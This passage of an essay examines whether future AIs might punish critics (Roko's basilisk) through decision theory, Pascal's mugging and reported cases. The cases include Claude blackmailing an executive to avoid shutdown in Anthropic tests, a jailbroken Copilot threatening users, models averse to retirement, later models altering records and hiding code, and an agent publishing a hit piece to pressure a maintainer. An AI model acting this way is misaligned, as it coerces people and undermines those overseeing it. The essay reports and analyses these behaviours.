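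Ana has one advantage over the AI in retro blackmail. The researcher had that AI's code before it could rewrite itself, but Ana can act long before the AI threatening her exists. Publicly binding herself to keep posting could cause that future AI to learn that threats don't work on her. Even CDT might recommend this, provided she could make the commitment stick and the AI took it into account.

### Where the comparison with blackmail breaks down

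In both published problems, the blackmailer has to do something, such as start a program or release a virus, before the target can lose anything. A blackmailer who predicts that the target will refuse doesn't take that step. Ana's AI needs no such step, and by the time it does anything to her, she has already posted or kept quiet. Her refusal can therefore protect her only by removing its motive to punish her.

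A blackmail letter also contains terms, so the target of mechanical blackmail knows what is demanded, the deadline and how to stop the program. Ana has to make up the terms of the threat she fears. She might decide that mild criticism is safe, that she must delete her old posts too, or that she must write only praise. If she gives in to one version, she can imagine a stricter one the next day, and no blackmailer will ever confirm that she has done enough.

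Ana, however, has an option that someone who receives a letter does not. Throwing the letter away does not stop the program. But if Ana stops working out what a future AI might demand, her behaviour can no longer depend on what it would do, so it gains nothing by threatening her. Yudkowsky relied on this when he told Roko's readers not to think in detail about distant blackmailers.

The most serious difference is that people do not reliably follow any decision theory. Yitz thought that deleting tweets was irrational and deleted them anyway. In mechanical blackmail a little unreliability protects the target, because the blackmailer has so much to lose. Ana's AI risks only 1 for a chance of 20. If she would certainly post when she expected to be spared, the earlier sums give the AI a motive to punish once her chance of giving in to an expected punishment is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A resolution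 to post that fails one time in ten would still leave the AI with a motive. (All this assumes that Ana can tell punishers from other AIs.)

### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

Many philosophers reject FDT's advice. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, explained why in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim will certainly never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone later. "Of course you should pay!" Schwarz writes. Under FDT, the victim should refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

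The example is slightly less damaging to FDT than it looks. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. By the calculation used for mechanical blackmail, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer would wrongly target a refuser less than one time in a million. If the error rate were one in 100,000, refusing would cost $10 on average, and FDT would recommend paying, as Schwarz does. They disagree only about blackmailers who are almost never wrong, but an FDT agent targeted by one of them in error would still accept ruin to save a dollar.

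Schwarz doesn't claim that this case refutes FDT. He thinks refusing to pay would be insane, Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational, and he says neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The two sides also measure success differently. CDT agents do far better than FDT agents among people who have received the letter, but FDT agents may do better overall when the count includes people who never get a letter because they would refuse. Schwarz accepts that an engineer trying to build a successful agent would care about the second comparison, but he doesn't think it determines what someone holding a letter should do.

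A commenter replied that an FDT agent would never refuse and suffer for it if the predictor were perfect, and rarely would if the predictor were merely very good. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He thought a fairer test was which theory does better across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but admitted that he couldn't prove this either. On LessWrong, the user dxu argued that the person reading the letter can't assume they are real, because they may be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and could do nothing to become hypothetical.

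He also described a case in which he thinks FDT agents have worse lives than CDT agents. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and happy. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do best in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz thinks this notion of fairness is tailored to FDT.

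Schwarz's objection supports Ana's fear less than it might seem to, because it concerns a victim who has already received a demand, and Ana has received none. Under CDT, the victim of a real threat should give in, but a threatener should also drop a threat that has failed. So if Schwarz is right that an agent should deal with the situation it is actually in, the AI in 2040 should spare Ana, since punishing her can't undo her post.

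Schwarz suggests that people can also resist blackmail by caring about something besides the money. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. For Ana, the satisfaction of not being bullied would have to be worth more than 990 to make up for certain punishment.

### How much has anyone proved?

Nobody disputes that the calculations in the blackmail problems follow from the assumptions. If the blackmailer acts only on her prediction, and the prediction depends on what the target's decision procedure would output, then refusing costs less than paying whenever her error rate is below 0.1%.

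Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that an agent using their version of FDT is given a description of which facts would change if its decision procedure produced a different answer. They call working out such descriptions perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Two years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had likewise reported that there was not yet a fully satisfactory account of how to do this.

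The difficulty is partly logical, because an agent whose procedure outputs "refuse" has to consider what would happen if the same procedure, given the same input, output "pay". This is like asking what would happen if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption. If suppositions in functional decision theory (FDT) worked that way, an agent could conclude that paying would bring ruin, or that it would bring a fortune. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who pays, which is at least possible.

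The description of mechanical blackmail specifies how the blackmailer's behavior depends on the victim's reasoning. In Ana's case, somebody would have to find out whether an AI trained in 2039 would follow a different rule if her reasoning in 2026 had come out differently. The claim that refusal would protect her therefore rests on an analogy with problems where this dependence is stipulated. The threat has the same gap, because it works only if her response depends on the AI's rule in this way.

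### What if the AI commits first?

An AI might ignore Ana's refusal. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes how this could happen between agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to any threat that is credible enough. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has thought things through. If both commit without knowing that the other has, they crash.

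Ana's fourteen-year head start doesn't guarantee that she commits first. Kokotajlo stresses that "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An AI in 2040 could adopt the rule "punish everyone who posted" without first considering how people like Ana would respond, and then stick to it. If Ana has committed to posting, they end up in the cell of the table that is worst for both. The AI loses 1 there and Ana loses 1,000, so the AI has much less to lose by risking that outcome.

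This is a weakness in the case for refusal, and it gets worse when there are many critics. Suppose that six critics in a hundred would post unless they foresaw punishment, and the other ninety-four would post regardless. If the AI punishes everyone who posts, it gains 120 from the six and loses 94 on the rest, for a net gain of 26. The ninety-four have refused to be blackmailed, and the AI punishes them anyway. A mechanical blackmailer would not write to people like that. An AI could also spare them, and avoid losing the 94, if it knew its critics well enough to judge from the rest of their writing whether a threat would have worked. But if it spared people merely because they had posted, it would have no threat left, since anyone could become exempt by posting.

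Refusal protects critics best when nearly all of them refuse. If fewer than about 5% give in, the AI loses by punishing.

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races arise only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. In his example, two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other person insists on $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. Yudkowsky doesn't have to commit first, and the two still reach a deal most of the time. Ana could do the same by giving in less than one time in twenty-one, which would make the threat unprofitable.

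This works only if the AI considers her policy before settling on its own. Kokotajlo worried that it might not. Even an intelligent AI might make this mistake, he argued, because the pressure to commit early could lead it to commit before it was wise enough to see the problem. He also thought AIs might be able to bind themselves far more firmly than people can, by altering their code. But he presented this as a possibility that deserved more thought, and said he was not certain it was a big problem. His examples involve powerful agents who have much to gain from each other. It is harder to see why an AI would rush into a permanent commitment over old posts, when thinking a little longer might show it that it gains nothing from the punishments.

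### Telling a threat from a trade

Someone who refused to respond to any prediction of another agent's behaviour would lose a lot. For instance, they would defect against their own copy in the prisoner's dilemma and get a payoff of 1 instead of 10. In a 2010 comment to Roko, Yudkowsky described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people engage in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He wrote that people should treat this as obvious until somebody could prove it formally. Following this rule requires being able to tell a trade from a threat.

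The payoffs alone are not enough to decide whether to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade. When a blackmailer threatens to publish a photograph, he and his victim both do better if she pays him $5,000 than if he publishes it, just as a buyer and a seller both do better with a sale than without one.

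To tell blackmail from ordinary bargaining, you need a baseline, which is what would have happened if the other agent had made no demand. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* defines blackmail as leaving you with two options that are both worse for you than the baseline, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the baseline is worse for you than the options on offer. If the AI had no interest in influencing Ana, she would post and get 10. Its threat leaves her with 0 or −990, so it is blackmail. If it instead offered her a reward worth 15 for staying silent, she could choose between 15 and 10 and would have no reason to object.

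A commenter on LessWrong proposed a related test. In extortion, the target is better off if others know that she won't respond, while in trade she is better off if they know that she will. This gives the same results for Ana as the previous test. She ends up with 10 instead of 0 if the AI knows she won't respond to threats, but with 10 instead of 15 if it knows she won't respond to offers.

Baselines are often open to dispute, though. Another LessWrong discussion included the example of a photographer who accidentally catches an adulterous couple in the background of a picture. Charging the couple to suppress it looks like a trade if he was going to sell the picture anyway, but like blackmail if he took it in order to charge them. He might also have no such plan but work in places where couples often meet, because photographers who work elsewhere go out of business.

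A future AI could raise the same difficulty. Suppose it gives everyone a share of enormous new wealth, but gives former critics half as much. It is punishing them if the baseline is an equal share, but giving them a smaller gift if the baseline is a world in which it gives nothing away. A threatener could even manipulate the baseline. As one LessWrong user pointed out, a person who made themselves sadistic could present their threats as offers. An AI that acquired a taste for hurting critics could likewise claim to be offering Ana its restraint in exchange for her silence.

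Disagreement about the baseline can be dangerous even when everyone means to resist bullying. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for a fair division, and they sometimes give different results. When the AIs meet, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war. The problem is smaller for Ana, at least in the standard version of the threat. An AI that would otherwise have had no interest in hurting her, and does so only to influence what she writes, is blackmailing her on either test.

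### Can ordinary people refuse?

Some people on LessWrong accept that a well-designed agent would refuse to give in but still don't find this reassuring. One of them argued that someone who has already thought about the threat in detail may learn about committing to refuse too late to be sure it will help. The same writer argued that individuals can't exempt themselves by declaring that they refuse, because an AI might choose its policy based on all the many people who find the basilisk disturbing, some of whom seem likely to act on it.

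The point about groups is sound, as the six critics in a hundred show. But people can be disturbed by an idea without obeying it, and only the number who keep quiet because of what the AI would do matters to it. The writer offered no evidence about that number.

The worry about being too late is weaker. In retro blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's code, but an FDT agent can still refuse because the researcher is predicting what it will end up doing. Similarly, an AI might know Ana's thoughts up to now, but it might also know what she does next. She also doesn't need a perfect record. If she deleted a post last year but publishes one today, the threat hasn't kept her silent today.

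Another LessWrong user replied to such worries that whether acausal extortion works depends on whether people choose to act on it, so the question has no objective answer. A second user thought the most reliable way to reduce future harm was to ignore every particular threat one can imagine, since giving in to one extortionist encourages others. Neither user claimed to have a proof. The person who had raised the question doubted that committing to refuse was as simple as others claimed, and said that even a small remaining chance of torture was too much to be complacent about.

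Ana can refuse even if she is afraid or hasn't decided which decision theory is correct. The AI gets its 20 only if she stays silent, so if she posts despite her fear, it gets nothing.

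## Do AI models treat their critics worse?

Ana fears a machine that nobody has built, but people can test existing models by asking them about their critics and comparing the answers. If a model were hostile to a critic, the hostility could come from the text the model learned from, or from a document that software had just placed in its input, without any acausal reasoning.

The best-known case is that of Kevin Roose, the New York Times journalist whose long conversation with Sydney appeared in February 2023.

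### Kevin Roose's reputation among chatbots

Roose wrote in the Times in 2024 that for months after his article went viral, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots that seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. In one example, someone asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" It replied with a bitter rant several paragraphs long that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." Llama 3 had no connection with Microsoft or Bing, and Meta released it more than a year after the Sydney episode.

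Roose thought the models were hostile because they had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot, so they "saw me as a threat". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Roose's situation to a real-life Roko's basilisk. Roose set out to learn how he could improve his reputation among chatbots. If their hostility came from text about him, different text might change it.

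Karpathy's joking comparison fits in one respect, since a later AI did insult someone who had embarrassed an earlier one. But Roose hadn't foreseen this when he wrote about Sydney, so the prospect could not have influenced him. The "punishment" was also a few paragraphs of insults that Llama 3 showed to somebody else.

The screenshots are weak evidence that the models treated Roose worse than other people, because readers had no reason to send him the boring replies. The question to Llama 3 was also leading, since it asked about feelings and "these days" implied that the chatbot and Roose had a history.

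A fair test would turn off web search and ask a model the same neutral question many times about Roose and about similar journalists who had never criticised a chatbot. If 20 in 100 replies were hostile to Roose and 19 in 100 were hostile to the others, his criticism would explain very little of the hostility. The test could also check whether the model gave Roose worse help, since a model could be rude about someone and still summarise their articles accurately.

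### Hostility without a grudge

Even if the rant about Roose was typical of Llama 3, text prediction could explain it. Many of the web pages that mention both Roose and a chatbot's feelings are about Sydney, which became notorious because of his article. A model trained on those pages could learn that an AI character is likely to be bitter when asked about Roose. It could then produce the rant just by continuing the conversation in that character's voice, without a list of enemies or any plan to harm him.

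Developers fine-tune chatbots to stay in character as a polite assistant, but users can sometimes bring out a different character. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a prompt that made Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and claim to be the user's master. It told one user to kneel and beg for mercy, and threatened punishment with "pain, torture, and death". Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it within days. The prompt and any argument that followed provoked these basilisk-like threats. Users didn't need to have written anything hostile about AI beforehand.

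An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supports the idea that the character matters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research, and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved much less often when the AI was called Claude than when it had a name chosen at random. They suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go, while safety training has attached better behaviour to the name Claude. (Even under that name, the rate was still quite high.)

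Gwern Branwen expected Sydney's character to outlast the product, but he thinks the character will be hard to bring out of later models in normal use. Anyone who succeeds may need such an elaborate prompt that other people will say the prompt produced the character.

Hostility of this kind could still hurt people. If a company used a model to rank job applicants, and the model's associations with Roose's name lowered his score, he could miss out on the job even if nothing in the model resembled a grudge.

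### What stories about evil AI taught Claude

Anthropic found stronger evidence that text about AI can affect what a model does. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes one of its test scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4 monitors email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair, which the model threatens to expose. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) reports that versions of Claude resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened their goals or existence. Anthropic reported similar problems in other companies' models.

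In May 2026 Anthropic blamed this mainly on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, 2026). Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?" and then added, "Maybe me too." "Yud" is Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning that AI could kill everyone.

The technical post by Kutasov and colleagues is more careful. They considered three explanations:

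- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Some other part of Claude's later training had generalised badly.
- The safety training had gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text.

They think the third is largely responsible. Most of the training in good behaviour had been ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test let the model use tools. They think the model most likely learned how AIs behave in such situations from science fiction.

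To test this, the researchers generated new stories in which AIs behave well by the standards of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act. The stories were obviously fictional, and the researchers did not aim them at blackmail or the other test scenarios. They trained one model on the stories and then gave it some generic chat training, while a second model had only the chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less. With a larger collection that combined stories with other documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

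They also tried training on example conversations. These results for Claude Sonnet 4 are averages over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
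| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the larger set of examples, even though it had about one twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that models benefit from learning why an action is right in addition to seeing examples of it.

Thubron reports that, according to Anthropic, its models have not blackmailed anyone in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5. This result covers only the situations Anthropic tested. Kutasov and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. In later simulations, Anthropic found that models failed in other ways, including altering records and hiding a code change.

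The drop from 65% to 19% is good evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves in situations not covered in the text, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not retrain a model without the bad ones, and good stories might help even if the model had learned blackmail from crime novels about humans. They say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

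Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model would take revenge on the people who wrote the dystopian stories. Kyle, who hadn't written any science fiction, was threatened because he was about to shut the model down. The model used information it had found in his company's email, and it made the threat while he could still change his mind. If dystopian fiction made Claude more dangerous, the danger was to anyone in Kyle's position, not to novelists in particular.

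Criticising AI is also different from portraying an AI that behaves badly. When Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about its constitution, they asked for a range of tones and said that some documents would probably be critical, but they forbade any quotation in which Claude violated the constitution. They were evidently more worried about examples of bad behaviour than about criticism.

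A single post would hardly matter in either case. The smaller set of stories contained 14 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If Ana's post were 50 tokens long, it would take 280,000 posts like hers to equal that amount. Even this comparison probably overstates her post's influence, because the stories were used in a concentrated course of extra training.

A slightly different worry is that rude conversations with chatbots are bad training data. Mowshowitz, in *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*, quotes the technology executive Aaron Levie, who doesn't believe AI is conscious but would rather not train future models on "endless content of humans being rude to models". This is plausible, but Anthropic's experiments didn't test it, because they varied how the AI characters behaved, not how rude people were to them. Some of the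 most useful stories showed an AI staying calm in difficult conversations. A transcript of someone swearing at a chatbot might therefore do little harm if the chatbot responds well.

### Can a model tell who wrote what?

A model has to connect an old remark to Ana before it can treat her worse because of it. If she posted under a pseudonym, the model may have to infer the author from the writing itself, which models can sometimes do.

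This ability can develop in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet fine-tuned into an assistant. Identifying the writer helps the model predict the next word, because people have favourite subjects and turns of phrase. Understanding AI reported in February 2026 that one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, recognised the journalist Timothy B. Lee from 143 words, which is shorter than many forum comments.

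Lee, however, is unusually easy to recognise from his writing, because he has published a great deal under his own name and a model has many examples linking that name to his style. Someone who has written forty posts under a pseudonym may also have a distinctive style, but the training data may never connect it with a real name. The model could at most infer that the same person probably wrote all the posts.

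Even a very accurate system would have trouble identifying an anonymous author among many people. Suppose it compares an anonymous insult with writing by a million people, always recognises the real author, and wrongly matches only one in 10,000 of the others. It will then produce about 100 false matches along with the correct one, so each match has only about a 1% chance of being right. If other clues, such as the author's job and city, narrow the field to 1,000 people, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.1, and a match is right about 91% of the time.

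Pseudonyms therefore protect people less if they also reveal a lot about their lives. (A sufficiently spiteful AI might not mind punishing the 100 innocent people as well, but then staying silent would not have protected them.)

Lee's case shows that a model can name the author of a passage. But to hold Ana's old posts against her when she opened a chat under her real name, a model would have to recall the posts from her name. It might be unable to do this even if it could guess that she wrote them when shown the text.

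### Showing Claude its predecessors' transcripts

Some people worry about how they treat chatbots in private as well as what they say about them in public. *The hidden cost of our lies to AI* questions the common assumption that private chats have no consequences because an AI won't remember them or hold grudges. It cites a leaked prompt in which the software company Codeium told an AI to play a coder who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment and whose predecessor "was killed for not validating their work".

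datawitch (2026), in *Basilisk-lite*, a LessWrong post from November, describes hearing a few people say that they avoid AI because future models might judge them for how they treat current ones. datawitch had more reason to worry than most. In early conversations with Claude models, datawitch had viewed them with suspicion and contempt, used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), and sometimes cursed at them when stressed.

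datawitch kept all the transcripts in an archive that newer Claude models can search, and occasionally asked them to look through the old conversations and give their opinion. The results were mixed. Mythos, one of the newer models, always condemned the jailbreaks, and in one reply it called them "a real wrong". It was more forgiving of the verbal abuse. Earlier models had tended to treat the abuse as a sign of stress and respond with compassion, and Mythos's replies endorsed that response. datawitch concluded that the fear of future models' judgement is "massively overstated".

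This is encouraging, but it comes from one person's archive and one company's models. The models had the transcripts only because datawitch stored them and let the models search them. datawitch writes that future models "will know" about the bad things people did to earlier ones, but for models in general this is true only in the sense that they will have read about such things.

What a model says about an old insult may also depend on who is asking. Mowshowitz, in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, warns that the circumstances of a conversation strongly affect how models talk about their inner experience and welfare. datawitch was asking about datawitch's own behaviour, and Mythos might have been harsher or kinder about an anonymous stranger. A better test would give a model the same task with and without the abusive transcripts in its input and compare the quality of its work.

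Fiora Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that the way companies retire them is bad for alignment. On this view, the problem is how AI companies treat their models, and it has little to do with an individual who once swore at a chatbot.

In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Davies (2026) quotes the rule in *sticks and stones and chatbots*. It is for extreme cases and does not apply to ordinary frustration, pushback or testing. Anthropic enforces it mainly by letting Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026) adds that the company can restrict these users' accounts, and that criticism is still acceptable.

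A user who is cruel enough to Claude may get worse service. But Anthropic announced the rule in advance, and it concerns how people treat the model in conversation, so someone who has spent years calling Claude a menace on social media hasn't broken it.

Davies asks why it should be possible to be cruel to Claude at all. He argues that how a model processes insults is a design choice, so Anthropic could simply instruct Claude that "words can never hurt you". An instruction might not be enough to change what the model has learned about insults. But if developers can influence how a model reacts to abuse, their decisions partly determine whether future models resent people's remarks.

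### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent did something much closer to retaliation. An agent is an AI system that can act by itself, such as by writing code and publishing web pages. This one, which used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on software called OpenClaw, submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change.

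According to Willison's (2026) independent account, the agent replied to the rejection with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. He described the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

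It was unclear at first whether a person had ordered the attack. Shambaugh thought this was entirely possible, but he also thought the agent might have acted unprompted because of its "soul document", a file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. The default version includes the advice to "have opinions" and the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." He suggested that an agent with instructions like these could have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity.

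The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator apologised and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh noted that the operator had not explained why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

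There is little doubt that the attack took place, but the only evidence that nobody ordered it is the operator's word. Shambaugh thought it made little difference whether anyone had, since the agent had been willing to write the post either way and one person could now run a hundred such agents. A commenter called ag disagreed, and thought it far more likely that the operator had wanted to punish Shambaugh and scare other maintainers. Blurring the line between people's bad behaviour and AI output, ag said, lets people pass off deliberate harm as an innocent error. I think ag is right that the difference matters when asking whether models turn on their critics, because an attack ordered by the operator would mainly show that people can use AI to harass someone.

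Even if the agent acted alone, its situation was very different from that of an AI punishing Ana in 2040. Shambaugh could still have accepted the code, so the agent had something to gain by pressuring him. It also didn't need training data to identify him, because he had rejected its code under his own name in a public discussion. It attacked him over a current dispute, and nothing in his account suggests that it was reacting to anything he had written about AI years earlier.

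The attack had some effect. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than to his account of the incident. Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that included quotations Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that its reporters had used a chatbot that made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI agents. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

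Shambaugh had already wondered how another AI agent would interpret the story if it searched for him online. An agent checking his background for an employer might find the attack or the invented quotations and recommend against hiring him. This could happen without any hostility to critics of AI if the agent relied on what it found.

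## Does a small chance of punishment justify keeping quiet?

Ana could agree with every objection to the threat and still hesitate to post. Some of the objections depend on decision theories that philosophers dispute, and all of them concern an AI that nobody has built, so she can't rule out that they are wrong. If the punishment were bad enough, even a tiny chance of it might outweigh any benefit she gets from posting.

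The chance of punishment needed to justify silence depends on how much a post is worth and how bad the punishment would be. Posting is worth 10 units to Ana and punishment would do her 1,000 units of harm, so silence is better only if posting raises her chance of punishment by more than one percentage point. If she imagines something like Roko's "living hell" and puts the harm at 1 billion, an increase of more than one in 100 million is enough. According to a LessWrong commenter, someone once asked Nate Soares whether the chance that such a punishment would be worth an AI's while could really be below one in 10²⁴, and he answered, "Flatly: yes." Few people could honestly be that sure of such a long argument.

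### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

This fallback argument resembles one by the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, he argued that the potential benefits of believing in God are so vast that betting on God's existence is rational even if it is unlikely. An infinite reward has infinite expected value at any ordinary probability above zero.

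Yudkowsky described a finite version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, a smaller number, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. The probability that the stranger is telling the truth is very small, but not nearly small enough to offset 3^^^^3 deaths. Yudkowsky expected most people to laugh and keep their money. He worried that for an AI that strictly calculated expected values, tiny chances of enormous harm might override all its other goals.

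Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days for the loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

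Ana's case is odder than Pascal's because she came up with the threat and the size of the punishment herself, rather than hearing them from a mugger. One LessWrong user told a worried user that their own brain was mugging them.

### Refusing the mugger

Early in the dialogue, Pascal says he sees perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of 20,000. This is a good reply, but he then forgets it. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to it. If the chance of delivery falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

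In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue with a formula of this kind. Pascal puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at less than one in *x* million, so his expected gain is always below a millionth of a day. They also point out that someone with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that the mugger lacks them.

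Similarly, Ana's AI would get 20 from her silence however horrible the punishment was, so its motive doesn't grow with her fear. A post is also less of a threat to an AI powerful enough to inflict a living hell. But Hiller and Hasan's mugger gets Pascal to admit that he has no independent reason for his formulas and that he adjusts them to avoid paying. Ana has the same problem. A spiteful AI might not care about proportion, and an AI willing to hurt her for a day might be almost as willing to do it for a thousand years.

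One could also deny that value is unlimited. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded, so outcomes can always get better for him. If nothing could be worse for Ana than −1,000,000, she could ignore any chance of punishment below one in 100,000. This limits the stakes, but somebody has to choose the bound. A low bound makes her nearly indifferent between a terrible harm and a far worse one, while a high one leaves her open to most muggings.

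Or she could ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 LessWrong post, defends this and concedes that the cut-off is a bit arbitrary. A deeper problem is that one can divide a large risk into many tiny ones. In Hiller and Hasan's example, the mugger may be about to knock Pascal out. The chance that he does so in any given quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal should still step back.

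*Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, by Kaczmarek, argues that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, but not those that are merely improbable. Kaczmarek compares a man who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Neither is likely to save anyone, but the magic would work only if our best understanding of the world were badly wrong, whereas snow in Los Angeles is just unusual weather. Kaczmarek would ignore the magician and accept the warlord's gamble. Ana probably can't dismiss her AI on this basis, because a powerful AI could hurt people out of spite without magic.

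Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who refuses to let tiny chances dominate their decisions must accept other strange results, such as letting their ranking of options depend on events in ancient Egypt that none of the options affects. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* extends the problem to uncertainty about which moral view is right. If Ana gives any credence to the view that tiny chances of vast value count in full, that view may determine her decisions, because so much more is at stake if it is true. No general rule for small probabilities is secure enough to settle Ana's case, so it matters what else might happen to her if she keeps quiet.

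### AIs that would punish her silence

Many critics of Pascal's wager reply that there could be other gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps the most common view is that this objection is decisive, though he disputes an ambitious version of the objection.

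Hiller and Hasan apply the idea to the mugging. A stranger asks what will happen if Pascal refuses. One of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this is less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so the two possibilities cancel out. They cancel only because they are equally likely and equally valuable. Pascal should still back away from a man who might hit him, because backing away lowers that risk.

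Ana can also imagine AIs that would punish her for keeping quiet. One might resent people who hid the faults of earlier systems. A LessWrong user suggested two AIs that hate each other and each torture anyone who helped the other to exist. Roko's original AI would also punish silence, since someone who noticed a dangerous fault in an AI and said nothing would have done too little about existential risk.

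Let *q* be the chance that an AI will punish Ana if she posts, and *r* the chance that one will punish her if she keeps quiet. Posting is worth 10 − 1,000*q* and silence is worth −1,000*r*, so posting is better when

*q* − *r* < 0.01.

| Chance of punishment for posting (*q*) | Chance of punishment for silence (*r*) | Value of posting | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 5 | 0 |
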